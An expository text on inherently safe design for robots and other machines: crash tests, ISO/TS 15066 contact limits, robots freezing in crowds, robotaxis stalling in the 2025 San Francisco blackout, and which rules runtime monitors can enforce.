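Engineers call a design inherently safe against a hazard if it removes the hazard, or makes it very small, instead of relying on a protective system to control it. For example, if a robot arm is too light and slow to injure anyone it hits, people near it stay safe even after its sensors fail or someone disables a protective device, such as by unscrewing an interlock from a guard door.

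Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI set out this principle in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces the lecture to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. Designers at the time usually accepted whatever quantity of hazardous material a process required, then added systems to control it. Kletz asked whether the plant needed that much. In CEP (2012), the institute's magazine, Dennis Hendershot lists four ways to apply the idea: use a less hazardous material, use less of it, keep it under milder conditions, and simplify the plant. For a robot, the closest equivalents are lower mass, speed and force.

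Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, designers should first make the design inherently safe, then add safeguards against the hazards that remain, and finally tell users about any that are still left. In the 2003 edition, ISO justified this order by noting that even well-designed safeguards "may fail or be violated" and that people may not follow instructions. The German surveys of defeated guards support this reasoning.

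### Physical limits and software limits

A physical limit bounds mass, speed, force or stored energy whatever the software commands, as a small motor does for force. A speed cap in a program may restrict the robot just as tightly, but only while the program works and nobody changes it. The Create 3's speed cap is a software limit. At full speed the robot has 2.3 times as much kinetic energy as at the cap, so anyone judging whether a collision would be harmless should use the full speed.

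A bump reflex acts only after contact, so it relies on limits to the robot's mass and speed to keep the impact mild. A 3 kg robot vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 0.14 J, about as much as a small apple gains by falling 14 cm. An 80 kg robot at 2 m/s has 160 J. Even if its bumper worked equally well, a person it hit would take most of the blow before the robot responded.

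### Crash tests with robot arms

*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reports crash tests of how much a robot can reduce injury after it hits someone. At the crash-test facility of Germany's automobile club, a 14 kg arm built by DLR, the German Aerospace Center, struck a standard crash-test dummy on the head, neck and chest at speeds of up to 2 m/s. At 2 m/s, a blow to the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was almost over before the torque in the arm's joints began to rise. Even with an ideally fast contact signal, the motors could not remove energy quickly enough to change the injury measures.

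Those measures were low anyway, all in the lowest quarter of the band that Euro NCAP colors green for the least risk of injury. The best known of them, the Head Injury Criterion, is based on how strongly and for how long a blow accelerates the head. The arm then struck a volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s, and head at up to 1.5 m/s, without causing injury. The arm's collision response was off during these tests.

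The researchers also tested industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg on a simplified dummy head. At 2 m/s, even the heaviest had at most about a 0.15 percent chance of causing a serious head injury, according to the criterion. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, extra mass hardly matters, because the head moves away before it can absorb more energy. Being hit by a huge robot at 2 m/s is much like running into a wall at that speed. Raising the speed to 3.7 m/s increased the estimated chance for the heaviest robot to 3.6 percent.

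Despite these results, a heavy robot could still injure someone. The Head Injury Criterion comes from car-crash research and mainly separates life-threatening injuries from lesser ones, so a low value does not rule out a broken cheekbone. Using deliberately cautious assumptions, the researchers estimate that a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 m/s could break most of the facial bones they studied.

The danger is much greater if the person cannot move away. The researchers simulated the force on the upper jaw when the robot hits a person's trapped head at 2 m/s. They put the force needed to break this bone at 660 N.

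| Robot's mass | Force on the trapped jaw |
|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1,200 N |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N |
| 235 kg | 5,100 N |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N |

Every robot would break the jaw, and mass now makes a large difference because the trapped head cannot recoil. At 1 m/s, the 14 kg arm would exert 600 N, just below the breaking point.

A light arm can also crush someone slowly. As the arm straightens, its joints gain leverage, and in theory the force it can exert grows without limit. For a rigid arm, the researchers calculated that a trapped jaw would break if the arm touched it anywhere in the last 27 cm before fully straightening. Collision detection reduced this distance to about 2 cm. A reactive safety layer is therefore worth adding even to a light arm, because it can stop a slow squeeze even though it cannot soften a fast blow.

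### Limits on contact

Collaborative robots work near people without a fence. In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that allows these robots to touch people if the force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, incorporated these limits unchanged. Under the new edition, a robot is no longer considered collaborative by itself; only a complete application can be, because the tool and the surroundings also affect whether contact is safe.

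The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. For a brief blow to a body part that can move away, both limits double, except on the face and skull. DGUV considers the doubling cautious, but it is based on a few older publications.

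Better evidence is now available. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested impacts and pinching on more than 100 people and calculated separate limits for all 29 points. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected its values to change in future editions, so it is a little disappointing that the 2025 standard kept them.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

To find a safe speed, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together, and the spring has absorbed an energy of ½*μv*². Here *v* is the speed at which they met, and *μ* is their reduced mass, *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with a force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

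*v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values. For the chest, the force limit is 140 N, the stiffness 25 N/mm and the mass 40 kg. The robot's effective mass is half that of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. For a blow to a chest that can move away:

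- reduced mass: 15 × 40 / (15 + 40) = 10.9 kg
- force limit: 2 × 140 = 280 N
- highest speed: 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s

If the same arm had an effective mass of only 4 kg, it could move at 0.93 m/s.

Zanella and colleagues argue that for a trapped body part, the calculation should use the robot's full effective mass, because the body cannot recoil. With the 15 kg arm and the undoubled force limits, this gives much lower speeds:

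| Body part | Free to move | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Face | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

For a trapped body part, the specification lowers only the force limit and still assumes that the body part can recoil. For the hand, this would permit a speed of 0.67 m/s. At that speed, the same formula gives a force of about 700 N on a fully trapped hand, five times the limit.

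Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that definitions in *ISO/TS 15066* also conflict. Suppose a robot traps a hand but backs away within half a second. Under one definition, this is clamping because the hand cannot move away, while another seems to exclude it because the contact is short. An engineer who treated this contact as a free blow would allow 1.35 m/s instead of 0.13 m/s. The formula is simple, but using it safely requires judging correctly whether someone could get trapped.

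### How much of a collaborative robot's safety is physical

Light links, rounded edges and padding are physical features, but many collaborative arms can move faster and push harder than the contact limits allow, so a control system has to monitor their force, speed and position. DGUV requires these monitoring functions to reach performance level d on the ISO 13849-1 scale. A robot that relies on them still has a protective system, so the premises about sensing, simplicity and staying switched on matter here too.

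The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, relaxes some safety requirements for physically limited robots. According to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, it sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed. IBF Solutions reports that the less powerful class usually needs only performance level b. This level allows its safety functions to fail at least three times as often as those of the more powerful class, which is reasonable if a failure can do little harm.

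Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using software to make an arm behave as if it were lighter, so the formula permits a higher speed. The DLR crash tests cast doubt on this for hard impacts, because the blow was over before the joints could respond. Padding seems more promising, since it makes the collision last longer and gives the robot time to react. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a soft, touch-sensitive skin connected to the emergency stop allowed a robot to move at 0.45 m/s in a clamping test, where the specification's formula gave 0.13 m/s.

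### What the limits cost

Zanella and colleagues calculated the loss of speed for a Franka Panda, a light research arm, carrying no load. If every collision could be ruled out except one with the chest of a person who had room to recoil, the robot could move at about 1.5 m/s on average. If trapping someone's face could not be ruled out, it would be limited to 0.10 m/s, and a movement of 1 meter would take 10 seconds instead of about 0.65. Cameras that tracked people could restore much of the speed, but the robot's safety would again depend on accurate sensing.

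The limits also restrict what the robot can carry. DGUV considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration, because their inertia usually pushes the force and pressure over the limits.

A small contact area can also lower a robot's permitted speed, because DGUV requires it to meet a pressure limit as well as a force limit. On the breastbone, the pressure limit for a brief blow is 240 N/cm², so a blunt tip of 0.1 cm² may exert only 24 N, which reduces the 15 kg arm's permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.05 m/s. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² would let a robot move twice as fast. But if the pressure is even, the 280 N force limit becomes the stricter one above about 1.2 cm², and a larger area then permits no more speed.

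Sharp tools are more dangerous than blunt ones. *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) examined injuries from tools such as scalpels and screwdrivers. In one test, a robot pushed a kitchen knife into a silicone block at 0.25 m/s, the speed then recommended for collaborative robots. With no collision response, the blade went in 35 mm at a force of 220 N, which is less than a robot is allowed to exert in a brief blunt blow to the chest.

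Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a weak robot handling a knife would be acceptable. Low force alone cannot make it acceptable. Hendershot notes that the property that makes gasoline useful also makes it dangerous, and the same is true of a knife's sharpness. The designer can cover the blade between cuts or keep people away from it, but either safeguard can fail. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) describes drop tests on pig and chicken specimens that could help set limits for hand injuries.

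### Reactors that cool themselves

Nuclear engineers apply the same idea to far larger amounts of energy. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in if the power fails. This stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at about 7 percent of full power initially and about half a percent a day later. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed, but the tsunami disabled the power supply for cooling, and three cores melted.

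On April 3, 1986, engineers in Idaho tested whether EBR-II, a small experimental reactor, could survive without its automatic shutdown or its main cooling pumps. They turned off both while the reactor was running at full power. As the core heated up, it expanded and more neutrons escaped, so the chain reaction died down by itself. Natural circulation of the liquid sodium coolant carried away the remaining heat, and the reactor was undamaged. In the Chernobyl accident about three weeks later, by contrast, boiling sped up the reaction.

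EBR-II also illustrates Hendershot's warning that a design is inherently safer only against particular hazards. Its sodium coolant could circulate without pumps, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

As with robots, limiting energy often reduces performance. In 2023, engineers in China cut off the active cooling of the two HTR-PM reactors, one at a time, and each cooled down naturally. Each reactor is designed to produce only 250 MW of heat, so that enough decay heat can escape through its walls. A large conventional reactor produces more than ten times as much heat in a smaller vessel.

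### Humanoids in the home

Physical limits are especially valuable in homes, where nobody can fence off the robot or train everyone who comes near it. ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots, though ISO suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere. The specification's pressure limits are based on data from healthy adults, so they may be too high for a small child or a frail person.

NEO, a home humanoid that 1X opened to orders in October 2025, weighs about 30 kg, less than half the 66 kg average that Prather and Keller give for humanoids. Its motors pull on tendons to move its limbs, and its body has a soft covering. Foam and textiles cover parts of Figure's humanoid, the Figure 03.

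A light robot can still be strong. 1X advertises that NEO can lift about 70 kg, which takes roughly 690 N. That is nearly five times the limit for force on an adult's trapped chest. A robot strong enough for heavy housework therefore needs working software to limit its force near people, even if it is light.

A standing humanoid also has potential energy that software cannot remove. If its center of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a 30 kg robot can release about 260 J in a fall, and a 66 kg robot about 580 J. The robot vacuum in the earlier example had 0.14 J. Padding and low weight make a fall less harmful, but a wheeled robot with most of its mass near the floor avoids much of the hazard.

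## Layers too cautious to let the machine work

A safety layer can satisfy most safety rules by keeping the robot still, since a robot that never moves won't run into anyone. The six-premise argument does not rule this out, because its conclusion is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A customer also wants a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as the robot delivering a parcel.

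A single collision disproves the claim that a robot never hits anyone. But no observation can disprove the claim that the robot will eventually deliver a parcel, because it might still do so later, however long it has stood still. Engineers can get around this by setting a deadline. "The robot delivers within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, because missing the deadline is a bad event that happens at a definite time.

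### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, explain why a robot can get stuck in a crowd that a person could walk through. They call this the freezing robot problem, and it develops in steps:

1. The planner predicts each pedestrian's path separately, from that person's recent movements.
2. The predictions become less certain further ahead, because there are no observations yet to correct them.
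3. Within a few seconds, the areas that the pedestrians might occupy cover most of the floor.
4. Every path forward crosses one of these areas, so the planner rejects them all.
5. The robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour.

If the planner's estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the person's predicted position is uncertain by 0.3 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. If the robot must stay two standard deviations from everyone, the gap between two people walking 4 m apart closes after 3.3 seconds, even if both keep walking straight ahead.

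Trautman and Krause argue that even perfect predictions of where pedestrians will walk would not solve the problem. Trautman (2013) gives the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. A planner that knew exactly where each pedestrian was going to walk would still have to fit the robot's path into the space they left free. Because the floor area is fixed, each additional pedestrian makes the best remaining path longer or riskier. In a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains, and uncertainty about where people will walk can only make this worse.

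A row of people walking side by side blocks a corridor even if a robot's planner predicts their paths perfectly. A person can usually get through because the row opens up. The planner wrongly treats the pedestrians' paths as fixed whatever the robot does.

The opposite assumption, that everyone will give way to the robot, would make it aggressive and possibly dangerous. Trautman and Krause instead treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. Their model assigns a probability to each combination of paths, including the robot's. It multiplies the separate probabilities of the individual paths, then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair of bodies at each moment:

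1 − *α*e^(−*d*²/(2*h*²)).

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalizes closeness. If *α* is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 at a distance of zero, 0.40 at *h* and 0.99 at 3*h*. A combination in which two bodies nearly collide therefore becomes very unlikely, while one in which both step aside a little remains plausible.

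The computer samples many combinations of paths and picks the most probable. The robot takes the first step of its own path, and the computer repeats the calculation with new observations. If a pedestrian does not make room, those observations soon outweigh the expectation that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

### Tests on video and in a cafeteria

Trautman first tested this method on video of pedestrians filmed from above a doorway in Zurich. In each of ten runs, a simulated robot had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian. The robot's path averaged 370 pixels with the joint model and 403 with separate predictions, compared with 378 for the pedestrians. The joint model did not shorten the path by bringing the robot closer to people. With the joint model, the robot came within 13 pixels of someone, roughly the width of a person, in one run, compared with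 two runs with separate predictions and three for the real pedestrians.

The people in the video had already made room for a human, so this test could not show whether they would do the same for a robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore sent a real robot 6 m across a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of a person and neither was managing to avoid the other, and the researchers counted that run as unsafe.

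| How the robot was controlled | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% |
| Joint model | 89 | 28% |
| Joint model that also estimates people's destinations | 108 | 19% |
| Human remote control | 85 | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the joint models, because more of their runs were in thin crowds. Judging by its results at each density, the better joint model would have been unsafe in about 32 percent of runs if it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the planner with separate predictions. That is still half the other planner's rate. Above 0.8 people per square meter, where people stand almost shoulder to shoulder, all the automatic planners that could steer failed consistently.

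The planner with separate predictions was too cautious about people. It often tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, which made the robot less safe because it could not steer precisely enough for this.

The researchers also tested a simple reactive planner, the closest of these designs to a reactive safety layer. It steered the robot straight toward the goal and predicted people's movements only half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from its top speed of 0.3 m/s. Ten times a second, it chose the highest speed with an acceptably low risk of collision. It was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square meter the robot stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin.

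A robot that sometimes freezes may still be unsafe when it moves. In later tests, reported by Trautman and Patel in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, a planner of this reactive type froze and collided too often to be worth deploying. One learned planner also froze, while another kept moving but collided too often.

The joint model works only if people notice the robot. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square meter, cafeteria customers hardly noticed the first version. The researchers therefore gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They also kept it turning in place while it looked for a path, because people could not tell whether a motionless robot was waiting for them or switched off.

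### Other ways to get stuck

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is around. Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes a case in which a sonar error leads the robot to choose a destination on the far side of a wall. The robot approaches until the pull of the destination roughly balances the repulsion of the wall. It then "sits still defeated by the obstacle" because the remaining movement is too small for the Avoid module to command.

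Two robots can deadlock even when their safety filters are working correctly. Suppose they meet head-on in a corridor, and each robot's filter prevents it from coming any closer. Both planners keep requesting 0.3 m/s straight ahead, and each filter outputs the permitted command closest to that request. Standing still differs from the request by 0.3 m/s, while moving sideways at 0.3 m/s differs by √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 m/s. Both robots therefore stand still until something else changes.

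On a highway, worst-case assumptions about braking can have a similar effect. With the numbers from the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example, a car at 30 m/s needs a gap of 39 m. To merge between two cars at that speed, it needs 39 m ahead, 39 m behind and about 5 m for its own length, or 83 m. Drivers who keep two seconds apart leave only 60 m. A human merges anyway and relies on the driver behind to slow down, but a car that strictly followed the rule would wait on the ramp until someone made room.

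Once on the highway, the car could keep falling behind traffic. If its brakes are so weak that it needs a gap of 79 m, other drivers will pull into the gap. A driver who pulls in halfway along leaves about 37 m, so the car has to drop back 42 m to restore the gap. If this happens every 20 seconds, the car travels about 2 m/s slower than the traffic around it, and even more drivers will want to pass.

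### When standing still does harm

Waiting in a cafeteria does little harm, but a stationary car can block an ambulance. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car waits until someone answers. This check works like an interlock, although it is part of the driving software rather than a separate layer beneath it.

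The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m. they sent far more requests than usual, and the remote workers fell behind. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

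*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, describes the consequences. At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this probably counts stops rather than cars.

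Texas introduced licensing and emergency-response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into emergency scenes. Making the cars less cautious in general might reduce the blocking, but more of them would probably drive into emergency scenes.

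Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state's new penalty applies when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. A deadline like this makes liveness enforceable, but 30 minutes is a long time when a patient in cardiac arrest can die within a few minutes.

A stopped machine does harm when someone needs the space it occupies or depends on the task it was doing. A stop can be safe at first and become dangerous later, even though nothing a simple layer measures has changed. For example, a car stopped at a dark traffic signal may block an ambulance that comes up behind it, but the car is no closer to hitting anything than it was before.

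### Measuring caution

The simplest measure of caution is the intervention rate, or how often the layer overrides the controller. A high rate may mean that the layer is too strict or that the controller is bad. The neural network in the Neural Simplex rover needed fewer interventions after retraining, although the layer's rules had not changed. Engineers therefore need to know how many interventions were unnecessary. The developers of Auto GCAS used pilots' judgments to set their 1.5-second criterion for identifying these. Waymo says that even a company reviewing its own cars' stops cannot always tell whether remote help was necessary unless an expert examines each one.

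Another measure compares the set of states the layer permits with the largest recoverable set. A layer that assumes half the true braking rate doubles the required stopping distance and so forbids many safe states. But the size of the set can mislead because some states matter more than others. A robot 60 cm wide has 10 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway. A layer that requires 12 cm of clearance prevents the robot from ever leaving the room, even though it forbids only a little of the floor.

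Engineers can also measure the time lost by comparing how long the task takes with and without the layer, but this measure can leave out the worst cases. The cafeteria study has no completed runs of the reactive planner at average densities above 0.55 people per square meter, because the robot waited for the crowd to thin, which lowered the run's average density. A graph of its travel times therefore does not include the crowds that stopped it completely.

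Any layer with imperfect sensors makes two kinds of error: it permits some dangerous actions and blocks some safe ones. Suppose a layer stops a robot when the measured clearance is below a threshold. In a dangerous encounter the true clearance is 40 cm, and in a harmless one it is 70 cm:

| Standard deviation of the sensor's error | Threshold | Dangerous encounters missed | Harmless encounters that cause a stop |
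|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 55 cm | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 cm | 65 cm | 0.6% | 31% |
| 5 cm | 55 cm | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while a better sensor reduces both. The number of unnecessary stops also depends on how rare danger is. If one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, the layer with the 65 cm threshold makes about 308 unnecessary stops for each dangerous encounter.

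### Getting the machine moving again

The joint model is one remedy for freezing, but it does not belong in the safety layer. It has to track people, predict their paths and sample thousands of combinations, and any safety guarantee would depend on strangers cooperating. It is more useful in the planner, where it can choose routes on which the safety layer rarely has to act. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) take a similar approach in *Frozone*, which predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot stuck or in their way and steers around that zone. They report over 80 percent less freezing in difficult scenarios. The safety layer can remain simple, but if it assumes the worst about every pedestrian, it may still stop the robot in a dense crowd.

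Rules for breaking deadlocks can also stay outside the layer. Brooks's robot had one in its Whenlook module, which started a search for a new route whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds. The two robots in the corridor could each sidestep to the left or right at random. They can pass if both move to their own left or both to their own right, so each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97 percent. The filters still check every movement, so a bad rule can waste time but cannot cause a collision that the filters would otherwise prevent.

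Such rules work less well when only one side follows them. In the cafeteria, Trautman tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method which guarantees that robots using it avoid collisions with each other and do not keep dodging to the same side. But the people there followed no such rule, and the robot had only noisy measurements of them. It sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight toward it.

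A third possibility is for the layer to slow the robot instead of stopping it. The cafeteria robot took half a second to stop from 0.3 m/s. In that time it traveled 7.5 cm, and a person walking toward it at 1.3 m/s would cover 65 cm. Ignoring delays, it therefore needed about 73 cm of clearance to stop before the person reached it. At 0.1 m/s, with the same braking, it would need only about 23 cm. A layer that lets the robot creep in tight spaces could keep it moving in denser crowds with hardly any extra code. If the robot is also too light and weak to hurt anyone at that speed, the layer could allow occasional contact.

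Other alternatives to stopping are much more complex. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, which is better than waiting in an intersection. But to pull over, a car has to find a suitable space, check that the way is clear and steer into it. Building this into the safety layer would bring back most of the complexity the layer was meant to avoid. Pulling over can also be dangerous, since the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while doing it.

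Remote help adds little software to the car, but it makes the car depend on a network and on enough people being available. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, the wait is usually short, but if 12 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and a car joining it after an hour waits 12 minutes. A disaster can increase requests and disrupt communications at the same time. The San Francisco power cut also affected cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

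Workers may also need to free the cars in a particular order. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker might have to move one car before another could leave. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

There is also little agreement on how remote assistance should work. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance. In a letter urging NHTSA to investigate, US senator Edward Markey (2026) writes that companies' standards and qualifications for remote workers vary widely.

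Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars. The change moves the decision from a person back to the driving software and leaves any collision-avoidance layer beneath it as simple as before. It is an improvement if the remote workers nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but if they often told cars to wait, more cars could now enter intersections when they should not.

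## Which harms a minimal layer can bound

A robot's stopping distance depends on its speed and brakes, not on its planner. If the layer keeps the robot inside the recoverable set, even a planner far better than any human cannot drive it down the stairs, because every command has to pass the same check. The best argument for putting reactive safety layers under controllers that keep improving is that the guarantee does not weaken as the controller grows more capable. This is true within the invariance proof's model because the proof places no condition on the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying safety does not get harder either.

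The guarantee covers only harms that the designers wrote into the recoverable set, and only when the controller causes them through commands that the layer checks. A planner that can talk could still ask someone to carry the robot downstairs. Premise 6 therefore requires that the layer can sense the harms that matter. This is nearly true of a robot that stacks boxes in a fenced cell, because it can do serious harm mainly by hitting or crushing someone, but much less true of one that cooks or looks after a patient.

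### Harms outside the guarantee

Some harms don't register on the layer's sensors. For example, a propane-powered floor-polishing robot in a badly ventilated building could fill a room with carbon monoxide while its bumper and cliff sensors give normal readings. A gas sensor that closes the fuel valve would prevent this and would be about as simple as a cliff sensor. Such gaps are often easy to close, but someone has to think of the hazard first.

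Sensors detect other harms too late for the layer to prevent them. If a robot injects a patient with the wrong drug, a heart monitor may soon detect the effect, but the layer cannot remove the drug from the patient's blood. The patient left the recoverable set at the moment of the injection, before any reading changed. To prevent the harm, the layer would have to determine that the drug was wrong and block the injection.

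Harm can also accumulate from actions that are safe one at a time. Suppose a pump gives 1 mg of morphine per press and accepts one press every six minutes. A patient who keeps pressing receives 10 mg an hour, or 240 mg a day, even though the layer approved every dose. A limit on the total dose over several hours would prevent this with a few more lines of code and a little memory. Such a limit does not work when the harm accumulates across many machines with different owners. In the Iberian blackout, each protective device responded to its own voltage, and no device added up the disconnections.

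A safety layer with a correct proof can still fail if its model leaves out a disturbance. A robot standing still 5 cm from a staircase is inside its recoverable set. If a child shoves it toward the edge at 0.5 m/s and its wheels can brake at 0.9 m/s², it needs 0.5² / (2 × 0.9) = 0.14 m to stop, so it falls. Designers can include shoves of up to 0.5 m/s in the model, as Hobbs and colleagues suggest for uncertainty in general. The robot then has to stay at least 14 cm from every edge, and a harder shove can still push it over.

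The hardest harms to bound are those defined by meaning. A care robot might pick up a bottle of pills, carry it slowly across the room and place it gently in a patient's hand. The speeds, forces and distances are the same whether the pills are the patient's own or a roommate's. The result of Wan and colleagues on identical inputs implies that a layer measuring only these quantities cannot block the wrong bottle without also blocking the right one.

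A minimal layer can replace a judgment about meaning with a lookup when an institution has already recorded the right answer. For example, a scanner can compare the barcode on a medicine bottle with the patient's prescription. This check is simple enough to verify, but it works only if the prescription is right and the bottle contains what its label states. Most household dangers have no such record; nobody keeps a list, for example, of all the objects that a robot should not put on a hot stove.

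### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have studied a similar question about programs. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is halt the program. He treats each run of the program as a sequence of steps. The monitor has access to the steps so far, but not to future steps or to what the program might have done instead. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

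1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. Otherwise the monitor would have to let the violation happen and hope for the remedy.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce anything else, including liveness properties. For example, it can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver them.

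Some privacy rules fail the first condition. Suppose a robot vacuum starts work only when its owner leaves home. A burglar who hears it through the wall learns that the house is empty, but no single run contains a forbidden step. The leak is the difference between what the robot does when the owner is out and what it would do if the owner were home. A monitor can still prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file, but it also blocks harmless messages. Locking the medicine cabinet against the care robot would similarly prevent it from bringing anyone their pills.

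A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. A delivery deadline is a safety property, but halting the robot does not enforce it, because time keeps passing. If the deadline were instead a number of program steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the last step. Physical machines often have this problem. For example, a falling humanoid robot keeps falling after its controller is halted.

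Schneider saw no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical systems, whose requirements are mostly safety properties. "Never hand a patient the wrong medicine" is also a safety property, so the theory does not rule out enforcing it. But the theory assumes that the monitor can recognize a forbidden step when the program is about to take it, and recognizing the wrong medicine is the difficult part.

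Schneider also warns that a rule against an act must cover every way of performing it. A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure. A robot that must not drop a knife can drop it by opening its gripper, gripping too weakly or knocking its hand against a table. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's memory. A robot fails this condition if its planner can change the safety settings.

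A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call such a monitor an edit automaton. It can suppress the program's actions or insert new ones. They require it to be sound (the resulting actions always obey the rule) and transparent (it preserves any run that was already valid).

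Their example of an enforceable liveness property is that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this, because a run without an audit might still get one later. An edit automaton does it as follows:

1. The program requests an action, such as a payment. The monitor holds it back but lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through.
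2. The monitor does the same with every later action.
3. When the program requests the audit, the monitor releases all the actions in their original order.
4. If the program never requests the audit, none of its actions take effect.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. For such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when the run so far has been valid at infinitely many points. All safety properties qualify, as do some liveness properties. A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed does not qualify, because a program could close each file in turn and still always have another open.

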